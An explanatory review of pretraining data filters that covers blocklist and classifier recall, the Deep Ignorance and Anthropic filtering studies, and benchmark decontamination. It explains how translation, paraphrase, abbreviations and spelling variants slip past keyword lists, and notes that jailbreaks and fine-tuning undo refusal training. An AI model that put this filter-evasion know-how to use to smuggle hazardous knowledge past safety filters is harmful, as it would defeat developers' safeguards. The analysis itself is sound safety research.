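# Translated, paraphrased and obfuscated text as gaps in pretraining data filters

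## What a pretraining filter is meant to remove and what counts as a gap

A large language model gets most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training. A program runs text from a large collection, the corpus, through the model and adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. The corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, mostly from the web, and nobody chooses the facts in it one by one. If it contains pages about measles, chess openings and Portuguese grammar, the model learns something about each. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline some requests.

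A pretraining filter removes documents, or parts of documents, from the corpus before pretraining begins. Much of this is general cleaning. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists near-duplicate text, not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal data among the material the model's developers removed or redacted, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future filtering. A more ambitious filter is meant to prevent a model from learning a whole subject. The target knowledge is the facts or skills that a developer wants the model not to learn.

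Researchers usually study such filters on a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of a series of models while preserving related biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. Their filters combined two common tools, a blocklist and a classifier filter. A blocklist is a list of words or phrases used to flag documents for removal or review. A classifier filter is a trained model that scores each document for target knowledge and removes those above a threshold.

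### Why remove the text when a model can learn to refuse

Training a model to refuse changes its replies but leaves most of its underlying abilities intact. Users can get around the refusal with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway) or with fine-tuning (further training on text they choose). Rathi and Radford conclude from the literature that removing a capability from a pretrained model is extremely hard.

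The difficulty is greatest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can also screen what users type and what the model returns. Once it releases the weights, it can't screen how others use them or recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid existing safeguards. Unlearning is meant to go deeper than training a model to refuse, by changing the model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. In their experiments, though, filtered models withstood fine-tuning far longer than models with unlearning safeguards.

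*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions expense, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as drawbacks of filtering. A model may also need some exposure to a harmful subject to handle requests about it properly. Studies of toxic language give this concern some support, since models trained on cleaner text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that the problem affects propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to comply, but not precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus. Rathi and Radford's result is consistent with this, as their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. The international report also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for factual subjects,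 where a leftover document also matters most because a single page can contain a complete fact.

### What a reference model is for

It is hard to show that a model lacks a piece of knowledge. A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Researchers therefore compare the model with a baseline, a reference model trained in the same way but without the target data.

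Yoon, Jun and No (2026) formalize this in *Position*. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the data whose effect should disappear. The retain set is D \ F, and the reference model is the output of Train(D \ F). By their definition, unlearning succeeds if the models it produces are at least approximately indistinguishable from those produced by retraining on D \ F. The definition compares distributions of models because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data differ.

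*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives a small example of why the comparison matters. It uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The original model repeats its training answer word for word on 23 of 40 questions about the material to forget. The reference model also gets two of those 23 right, on an author's gender and birthplace, presumably from cues such as the author's name, so correct answers to those two are not evidence of a failure to forget. The reference model cannot answer another of the 23, about what an author's parents did for a living. Over the whole forget set, it still scores 0.408 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the true answer, so a model that scores zero has not forgotten more thoroughly and has probably learned to refuse. The useful measure is residual access, which is how far a model still favours the right answer compared with the reference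 model.

Removing the documents in F may not remove the target knowledge, which is a subject rather than a list of documents. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still answer questions about F if duplicates, paraphrases or independent accounts of the same facts remain in D \ F. They do not count this as a failure, because they define unlearning as removing only the influence of F, but a developer filtering data to keep a model ignorant of the subject would have to.

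### Three ways a filtered model can still give the answer

The most direct explanation is that the filter left a document containing target knowledge in the corpus, called a surviving document. Often it survives because of its form, which is its language, script, wording, or format (such as prose, code, table or image). Ordinary deduplication looks for near-identical wording, so it does not catch translations or thorough paraphrases. These are semantic duplicates, texts with the same usable content as another but little overlap in words.

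*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which kept out unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. The model still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's holiday photographs of Mickey costumes and statues at places like Disney World. Rathi and Radford recount a similar case with text, in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English training documents that occasionally contained a French phrase.

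A model can also infer a missing fact from permitted text. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a tiger is defined as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can delete every mention of tigers, but "cat", "big" and "striped" all remain, and removing them too would impair what the model learns about zebras.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models assemble facts in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, already a capable chat model, on statements of the distance between a hidden city, labelled "City 50337" for instance, and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. There were five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements for each, and no statement named a hidden city. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name (Paris, for City 50337)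 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

That result is impressive, but the task was designed to make it possible. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to appear in safety-relevant settings, where the inferences are much more complex and the hints are scattered among irrelevant documents. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) also casts doubt on the ability. It finds that models reason easily from facts in the prompt but have difficulty with facts they have met only in training. This contrast doesn't always hold, since fine-tuning worked better than examples in the prompt on Treutlein and colleagues' tasks. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reviews later results, including one in which models fine-tuned to pick the risky option could sometimes describe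 themselves as risky, though no training example had stated this. Treutlein and colleagues based their reassuring 2024 assessment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better on each of the four tasks that both models attempted. It would be unwise to assume that the assessment holds for the much stronger models of 2026.

Finally, a corpus filter cannot stop a user from supplying the knowledge in the prompt or a search tool from fetching it. Shumailov and colleagues stress that supplying knowledge this way works even on a model that never trained on the material, provided the model can follow an explanation. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model.

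These explanations call for different remedies. If a document survived the filter, the developer can improve detection. If the model inferred the knowledge from permitted text, the developer can only remove more of that text, which also removes knowledge worth keeping, such as facts about zebras. If the knowledge came from the prompt, the available defences act on the running system or through post-training. Only a surviving document is a gap in the filter. An examiner can rule out the prompt by withholding the source material, but somebody has to search the corpus to tell whether a right answer came from a surviving document or from inference, because the answers look the same.

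### How a high recall can hide a gap

A filter's recall is the share of documents with target knowledge that it removes. Its precision is the share of removed documents that contain target knowledge. If a filter discards 20,000 documents and 9,000 of them contain target knowledge, its precision is 45%, and it removed the other 11,000 by mistake. Developers can usually raise recall by lowering the threshold for removal, but this reduces precision. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter with 44% precision at 98% recall, which removed over 8% of the training data, and O'Brien and colleagues say they deliberately over-filtered to miss less. Accepting lower precision doesn't always raise recall much, because even a longer list of English words would match little in a page of Hungarian.

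A single recall figure averages over every form in the test sample. Recall by form is the same share within one form, and it gives the number of surviving documents directly:

surviving documents = sum over forms of (documents in that form) × (1 − recall in that form)

Here "documents" means documents that contain target knowledge. Each document belongs to exactly one form, so a table written in French counts only once. The formula holds regardless of how the filter works. The following numbers are invented to show what it implies.

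| Form | Target documents | Recall | Removed | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 9,000 | 0.98 | 8,820 | 180 |
| Non-English text | 600 | 0.10 | 60 | 540 |
| Code or tables | 400 | 0.30 | 120 | 280 |
| All forms | 10,000 | 0.90 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Overall recall is 90%, but 820 of the 1,000 surviving documents are non-English text or code and tables, which together make up a tenth of the target material. A perfect filter for English prose would remove only the other 180, raising overall recall to 91.8%. Raising recall on non-English text from 0.10 to 0.50, which is still poor, would remove 240 more documents.

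Suppose the developer had tested the filter only on English prose. They would have measured a recall of 98% and expected about 200 of the 10,000 target documents to survive, when about 1,000 actually would. The measurement would have been accurate for English prose, but the developer would have been wrong to apply it to the rest of the corpus.

A single row can also hide gaps, just as one overall figure does, if it groups too many forms of text together. English prose includes textbooks, forum posts and papers in dense technical vocabulary, so a recall of 0.98 may average near-perfect recall on textbooks with much lower recall on the papers. How finely to divide the forms is a matter of judgement. A passing mention and a complete textbook chapter also count as one document each, so the count measures how many documents got through, not how much a model would learn from them.

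Filling in the table is the hard part in practice. Measuring recall for a form requires a sample of documents in that form that have been checked for target knowledge, and the number of target documents in each form is unknown until somebody looks for them. People outside the company can rarely check such a sample or search for the target documents. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filter had worked.

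## How keyword lists and classifiers decide, and what their reported recall covers

O'Brien and colleagues published details of their own filter, including the share of documents it removed and what was in the test set, so a reader can follow a document through the keyword list and the classifier. They report 98% recall for the keyword list, and their counts are detailed enough to work out which documents that figure covers.

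### From 15,231 papers to 6,178 terms

The researchers started with two collections of biomedical papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark, one with 24,453 papers containing target knowledge and the other with 66,360 papers on general biology. They built the blocklist from 15,231 of the target papers and held others back for tuning and testing. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms from each paper, with instructions to favour terms that rarely occur outside scientific writing. The same model then assessed each term on its own and kept it only if it was relevant to biological risk. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in target papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and the Latin name of a mosquito.

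A program searches every document for these terms and escalates any document with two or more for removal or a second check. The rest stay in the corpus, and nothing else checks them. The pretraining corpus held about 410 million documents. The blocklist escalated 8.42% of them, or 34.5 million, and passed the other 375 million.

Llama took the list's terms from papers and chose them because they are rare elsewhere, so a page that explains the same facts in everyday words may contain none of them. A three-sentence forum answer also passes more easily than a paper because it has less room for two listed terms. The filter also wrongly flags some pages because the 40% rule compares papers only with other papers. A word like "microcephaly" (an unusually small head at birth) can mark a specialised subject within the biomedical literature but still appear online in news stories and advice for parents.

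### The second stage can only put documents back

The second stage is a classifier filter based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that analyses text rather than generating it. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads at most 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and scores each chunk between 0 and 1. It removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The researchers report that this threshold removed about 5% of the data they applied it to, but they publish no recall for the classifier.

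The classifier sees only the documents that the blocklist has escalated. It can return a document to the corpus, but it can't catch one that the blocklist has passed. The recall of the two stages together is therefore a product:

recall of both stages = (recall of the blocklist) × (share of escalated target documents that the classifier removes)

If the blocklist finds 98% of the target documents and the classifier removes 95% of those, the joint recall is 93%. If the blocklist finds only 30% of the documents that have been translated, paraphrased or obfuscated, the joint recall for them is at most 30%, even with a perfect classifier. If a flag from either filter is enough to remove a document, the joint recall is at least as high as that of the better filter, but more of the harmless text is removed too.

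The two main versions of the filter make little use of the classifier. The strong filter omits it and removes every document the blocklist escalates. The weak filter does the same during pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens, so in both versions removal at that stage depended entirely on whether a document contained two listed terms. The weak filter uses the classifier only for annealing, a final stage of 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. It removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, against 9.36% for the strong filter, so the classifier restored nearly half of what the blocklist had escalated.

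The researchers also ran both stages over the pretraining data. This lowered general benchmark scores less than the first stage alone did. It also suppressed target knowledge slightly less, as expected, because the second stage can only restore documents that the first removed.

The blocklist runs first because looking up strings takes little computation and needs no graphics processors. The most compute-intensive version of the whole filter added 0.83% to the computation for training. Running the classifier on the entire pretraining corpus also seems feasible. The paper's figures for escalated documents imply that this would have taken between 2% and 3% of the training computation, assuming that the documents the blocklist passed are about as long as those it escalated. The classifier could then have caught a document without listed terms, but it's unclear whether it would have, because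 its training examples came from the same narrow sources as the blocklist's test.

### Which documents the 98% covers

O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist has 98.21% recall and 44.02% precision. The following breakdown of the test set is based on their published counts.

| Source of the test documents | With target knowledge | Without target knowledge | Had the blocklist already escalated them? |
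|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents, mostly papers | 2,444 | 7,483 | No |
| Rewrites by a language model | 7,338 | 5,401 | No |
| Web documents | 1,027 | 6,637 | Yes, all of them |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 | |

About nine in ten of the target documents are either papers from the collection that supplied the list's terms or rewrites of such papers. The test papers were not among the 15,231 used to produce the list, and the researchers kept all rewrites of a paper on the same side of the split, so no classifier was trained on one version and tested on another. The result is therefore good evidence that the list recognises unseen papers of the same kind.

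The web documents cannot be used to measure the blocklist's recall on ordinary pages, because the researchers drew them from documents it had already escalated, so it was certain to flag them all again. The published results support this. Recall is 98.02% of 9,782 target documents without the web documents and 98.21% of 10,809 with them, which is about 194 misses in both cases. The extra 1,027 target documents raised recall only by enlarging the total. The number of harmless documents flagged by mistake also rises by about 6,640, close to the 6,637 harmless web documents added. The test excluded any web page with target knowledge and fewer than two listed terms, which is the kind of page that the blocklist misses.

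The same counts give a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on web text. Across the training, tuning and test sets, Llama 3.3 70B labeled 8,538 of about 75,000 escalated web documents, or 11.4%, as containing target knowledge. Borderline cases counted as positive under its instructions, so the true share may be lower. If these documents are typical, the blocklist's precision on web text is about 11%, far below the reported 44%, and about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million documents it removed from the pretraining corpus contained target knowledge.

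Its recall on web text then depends on how many of the 375 million documents that passed contain target knowledge. Recall would be 98.21% only if about 72,000 of them did, or one in 5,200. If one in 1,000 did, recall would be 91%, and at one in 300 it would be 76%. The published figures give no basis for choosing among these numbers, and only checking a sample of the passed documents could settle it.

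O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the filters on the training corpora, because labelling enough documents would have been too hard. They argue that recall must have been sufficient, since the filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio. This argument is reasonable, and unlike the labelled set, the models' scores reflect training on every document that passed the filters, whatever its wording. But the models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the questions were in English. The scores also don't give separate recall figures for translated, paraphrased or obfuscated text. They support the claim that these models learned little of the tested material from documents the filters missed, though a larger model might learn more from the same documents.

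O'Brien and colleagues also looked at a few of the removed documents. Those that the weak filter took out of the annealing data include a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a programmer's question about protecting compiled code, and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. Each had passed through both stages. Mistakes on this scale did surprisingly little damage to the models' general abilities, and the researchers write in their summary that the work made them worry more about removing too little than too much.

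### What the rewrites do about form

The researchers note that their labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, while the web might carry the same knowledge in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, and that a classifier trained on papers might fail on these. They therefore used a language model to rewrite each target paper three times, as a lecture, an article and an exam. These rewrites make up 45,801 of the 67,517 target documents in the training set. They also had the model rewrite a sample of the general biology papers. Without those, the classifier could have learned to treat the lecture style itself as a sign of target knowledge.

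Testing on these rewrites is an improvement over testing on papers alone, and the 98% recall means that a change of genre does not by itself hide a text from the blocklist. But the prompts for the lecture and article versions required the model to keep all technical terminology, and the exam prompt required it to test technical knowledge specific to the document. The rewrites therefore vary tone and layout but keep nearly all the vocabulary, including the words the blocklist searches for, so they can't show how well it works when the vocabulary changes. The paper also reports the 194 misses only as a total, so recall can't be compared across genres.

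The reported recall does not cover languages other than English. The pretraining corpus, DCLM, is English web text, so a blocklist of English terms was a natural choice for it. A French document with none of those terms would never have reached the classifier. The annealing data did contain other languages, because one of its sources, a set of instruction examples called FLAN, has many translation exercises. The weak filter removed at least one English-to-French exercise whose only connection to biology was a mention of drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that exercises of this kind may have caused false alarms because they had trained the classifier only on English. This is one example with a tentative explanation, but a classifier can err in either direction on text unlike its training data. Removing too much unfamiliar text is less of a problem for keeping a model ignorant,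 though it also removes useful training data.

### When the best-scoring classifier made the filter worse

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a study that shows how far a test score can be from results on a real corpus. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of recognising it, which differ greatly in cost:

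- They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples.
- They gave a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written definition of harmful content and asked it to flag documents that matched.
- In two further versions, they compared how well two models predict a document's words, an ordinary one and one that had seen harmful documents. If the second predicts them much better, the document probably belongs with the harmful ones.
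- They trained a simple classifier on pairs of adjacent words.
- They compiled a list of names and scored each document by how densely the names occur in it.

The last method resembles the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues, but it scores documents by term density instead of counting two terms. A long document with one relevant paragraph can therefore pass because the rest of the text lowers its score, whereas the two-term rule is more likely to miss short documents, as described above.

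Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and its answers served as the harmless documents. For the harmful ones, a version of the model without the usual training to refuse answered questions from WMDP. The researchers then calculated an F1 score for most of the methods, which combines precision and recall:

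F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the fine-tuned small model was second with 0.94. Recall could be anywhere from 92% to 100% at an F1 of 0.96, and from 89% to 100% at 0.94, so the small model may have missed fewer harmful documents than Claude. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, although a developer who wants to keep harmful knowledge out of a model will usually care more about recall. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues has an F1 of only 0.61 on its own test set.

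Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the small model did the scanning. The researchers trained models on data from three versions of the filter: the small model alone, the small model in parallel with the list of names, and the small model followed by the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. Adding the names brought no consistent benefit. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifier with the best test score, made the filter less effective, and the resulting models did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

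Chen and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. They suggest that it may come from a distribution shift, meaning that the filter was tested on different kinds of documents from those it had to filter. The synthetic documents in the test were one model's answers to exam questions, so each had a single clear subject. Web pages mix subjects, mention things in passing and vary widely in style. A classifier can sort the synthetic documents almost perfectly and still make poor decisions about web pages. The researchers also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning lets a model learn it from examples.

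The arrangement of the steps probably contributed. If the second step reviewed only documents that the first had flagged, as the compute it needs suggests, it could only return documents to the corpus, including harmful ones it cleared by mistake. That would explain why the filter achieved less, but not why models did better than with no filter at all. Some of that result may be noise, since even the best filter shifted accuracy by only about three percentage points.

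For the final filter the researchers chose the fine-tuned small model alone. At their selected threshold it reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, on questions where guessing gives 25%. They express the effect as a share of the accuracy above chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the tests of harmless abilities. This doesn't show what share of the harmful documents the filter found. Much of the remaining advantage may come from documents the filter missed, but it may also come from inference from permitted text or from clues in the wording of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives 46% accuracy.

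Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents their classifiers had flagged and found that the content matched what they wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision but can't reveal what it missed. Their account does not state which languages the filter covered or whether it could recognise harmful content in code or tables. It mentions code only among the abilities they wanted to preserve.

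### What developers disclose about languages and formats

OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the 2025 model card for its open-weight models of that name, describes a text-only corpus of trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered the corpus for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The description does not report the filters' recall, list the languages they cover, or explain how they treat code and tables, which matters for a corpus with a focus on coding.

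*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of how much harm someone could do by modifying the same models, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. This is less selective than filtering, but it doesn't depend on recognising individual documents. Halving a dataset at random removes about half of its target documents, whatever their language or format. It leaves the other half in place, along with everything outside those datasets.

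OpenAI's *gpt 5* describes using the company's Moderation API (a service that flags harmful text) and safety classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of GPT-5's training data. The description names no languages or formats and mentions no filter for hazardous scientific knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves such filtering for later, so it has no coverage to report.

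*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented multilingual model, names the nine languages its toxicity filter covers: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The developers trained a small classifier for each language on top of a multilingual model that turns documents into numbers, then removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. The filter targets abusive language rather than knowledge, but readers can tell from the list which languages it does not cover, such as Hungarian.

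Even this does not give recall by language, because a fixed quota removes the same share of documents from every language, however much toxic text each contains. If 2% of the documents in one language are toxic and 10% in another, a 5% quota could remove all the toxic documents in the first and at most half in the second.

Companies may use filters they haven't described, and OpenAI may screen text in dozens of languages but have decided not to publish this. O'Brien and colleagues cite competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits as reasons for companies to keep their pretraining methods private. Safety is another reason, since a detailed account of a filter's weaknesses could help someone exploit them, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filter had removed. A list of covered languages with a recall figure for each would reveal much less than a blocklist or a set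 of removed documents.

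## Paraphrase, specialist vocabulary and disguised spelling

Text in English can also get past a filter built for English. A blocklist looks for exact strings, and so do most of the tools developers use to remove duplicate documents and test questions from a corpus. If a writer rephrases a point or spells a word unusually, these tools may not find a match.

### How programs measure overlap

Most string-matching tools work with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words (some tools count characters or tokens instead). In a check for n-gram overlap, a program treats two texts as copies if they share at least one n-gram of a chosen length. Jaccard similarity measures how much they share:

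J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of n-grams in the two texts. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no n-grams.

The table gives the Jaccard similarity between the sentence "Aspirin reduces the risk of a second myocardial infarction by preventing platelet aggregation" and two other versions of it. The first is a near-copy that replaces "second" with "further". The second is a paraphrase in everyday words: "Taking aspirin after a heart attack makes another one less likely, because it stops blood from clotting so easily."

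| Unit compared | One word changed | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 12/14 = 0.86 | 2/30 = 0.07 |
| Runs of 2 words | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0/30 = 0 |
| Runs of 3 words | 8/14 = 0.57 | 0/28 = 0 |
| Runs of 10 words | 0/8 = 0 | 0/14 = 0 |

The paraphrase shares only "aspirin" and "a" with the original. In the bottom row, changing one word in the middle of a 13-word sentence breaks every run of ten words. A whole page with a few edits would still contain many unbroken runs, so long n-grams catch lightly edited copies but miss a page that somebody has rewritten entirely in new words. Shorter n-grams don't solve the problem, because almost any two English texts share words like "a".

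Two texts can also overlap heavily and still differ in content. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) gives the example of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow an almost identical template and differ only in the name and a few attributes. A program that kept one of these articles and deleted the rest as copies would lose facts about every other commune.

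### How a change of vocabulary avoids a term list

A blocklist is harder to get past than a check for long n-grams, because it needs only one or two short strings to match. Suppose a developer wants to keep cardiology out of a model and flags any document containing two terms from a list that includes "myocardial infarction" and "platelet aggregation". The original aspirin sentence contains both, so it would still be flagged if a writer reworded everything around them. To pass, the text has to use other names for the same things, as ordinary writing often does.

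A health leaflet would use a lay term, such as "heart attack". Adding that phrase to the list would lower the filter's precision, because it also appears in novels, obituaries and jokes. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left such everyday phrases out of their list.

A doctor writing to a colleague might use "MI" for "myocardial infarction" (heart attack) and never spell it out. If the developer adds "MI" to the filter's keyword list, it will also match the postal abbreviation for Michigan. The developer could count "MI" only when it appears near other medical terms, but this works only if those terms are on the list too.

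An old textbook might use the term "coronary thrombosis", which doctors once used for both a heart attack and the clot that causes it. This gap is the easiest to close, since the phrase is rare outside medicine and adding it to the filter would reduce precision only slightly. But somebody has to think of the term first, because a list extracted from recent papers will lack any name that those papers no longer use.

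Even a listed term matches only text that spells it the same way. O'Brien and colleagues published a sample of 100 terms from their list, including "in situ hybridisation", which would miss the American spelling "hybridization". Another entry begins with "opaltm", apparently the brand name Opal with its trademark symbol converted to the letters "tm", so it matches only text with the same conversion error. The full list may include other spellings of these terms.

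A classifier filter that processes the whole passage represents each word in the context of the others, so it doesn't depend on any one word. For example, "aspirin", "heart" and "clotting" together can raise the score of the lay paraphrase. Context also helps with the abbreviation, because "MI" means myocardial infarction beside "chest pain" and Michigan beside "Detroit". The classifier is likely to be less reliable on the outdated name if its training data included few old texts, and on very short passages, which provide little context. In a two-stage filter, a lay page that the blocklist lets through never reaches the classifier.

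### Early evidence from rephrased test questions

Much of the evidence on paraphrase comes from decontamination, the removal of test questions from training data. If a model has seen the questions in a benchmark, its score overstates its ability. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test questions, then checked whether detectors could match each new version to its original. The changes were often mild. In one maths problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day".

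On reworded MMLU questions in algebra, sociology and US history, a check for shared 10-grams had an F1 score of 0. This is partly a result of the researchers' procedure, which had the model try again whenever a detector such as n-gram overlap still recognised the rewording. Their results for embedding search are more informative. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. With one embedding model, the search scored 0.985 in algebra and sociology and 0.805 in US history. With another, it scored nearly as high in algebra and sociology but only 0.11 in US history, where it missed most of the reworded questions.

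A similarity threshold that works for one subject can fail in another because questions in some subjects resemble one another more closely. Yang and colleagues got the most consistent results by using embeddings to find the closest candidates and then asking GPT-4 whether each pair was really the same question. This method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 in all three subjects.

The researchers also showed that a model can learn answers from reworded questions. Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, scored 54.8% on MMLU originally and 85.9% after 16 passes over a reworded version of the test. No model would be trained this heavily on test questions by accident, but the researchers did find reworded test items in real training data. In a sample of a large code corpus, they found matches for 18.9% of the tasks in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. In each of two datasets of instruction examples, they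 found matches for only 0.5% of MMLU. One of the MMLU matches was a description of the Reuben sandwich that names corned beef as its meat, which is what the test question asks. If a developer were filtering out information about sandwiches, that description would count as a document the filter missed.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that near-copies of a sequence reinforce a model's memorisation of it almost as well as exact copies do. They inserted 100-token sequences into a model's fine-tuning data and tested whether its predictions revealed which sequences it had seen. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a seen sequence above an unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. A single copy gave an AUC of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. One exact copy plus nine copies with four tokens replaced in each gave 0.87.

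Shilov and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrases had much less effect than copies with a few tokens replaced. They express the effect of an altered copy as a share of the effect of an exact one. In the models they report, this share was 0.60 to 0.65 when 10 of 100 tokens were replaced, but only 0.13 to 0.34 for paraphrases. Paraphrases that kept the most original wording had the highest share, which suggests that shared words accounted for most of the effect. The models were small, and the researchers note that larger ones trained from scratch might behave differently.

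This result is reassuring about whether a model will recite a text, but it is little evidence about whether the model learns the content. A model can learn from a leaflet that aspirin helps to prevent a second heart attack without getting better at predicting the sentence about platelet aggregation. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is closer to what a knowledge filter has to prevent, because their models answered the original questions after training on different wording.

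### A search through the training data of Olmo 3

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searches for semantic duplicates of benchmark items in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. It counts a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The two benchmarks with many duplicates were MBPP, a set of short Python tasks for beginners, and CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems.

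The researchers took a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, and computed an embedding for every chunk of text. They then compared each chunk with each test item by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each test item, they took the 0.1% of chunks with the highest similarity in each of five datasets and passed 100 of these to the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which judged whether each was a semantic duplicate. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs Flash had flagged.

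To measure the errors of the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers labelled 190 items by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that they considered the same task. When the training item was a harder problem that included the test item, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. These rates are rough, since most categories had only about 20 pairs.

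The search found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they checked only the closest matches. They also searched only a hundredth of the pretraining data. Wrongly accepted pairs push the other way, however. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs, and at that rate 100 unrelated candidates would almost always include a false match:

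1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

This assumes independent errors and no second check, but the study did have one. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of MBPP matches were duplicates, far more than errors at that rate could produce. For CodeForces, the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs in the hand-labelled sample.

The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs that each method removed.

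| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters (used for GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (used for GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Procedure used for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Procedure used for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than about 6.5%, and all of them together removed only 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP. The pairs came from a corpus that the Olmo team had already decontaminated, so the copies that are easiest to find may already have been removed. String matching would probably do better on raw text.

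Other developers rely on similar methods. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases and found that every named method works on strings. The Gemini 2.5 report also mentions a semantic method but doesn't name it.

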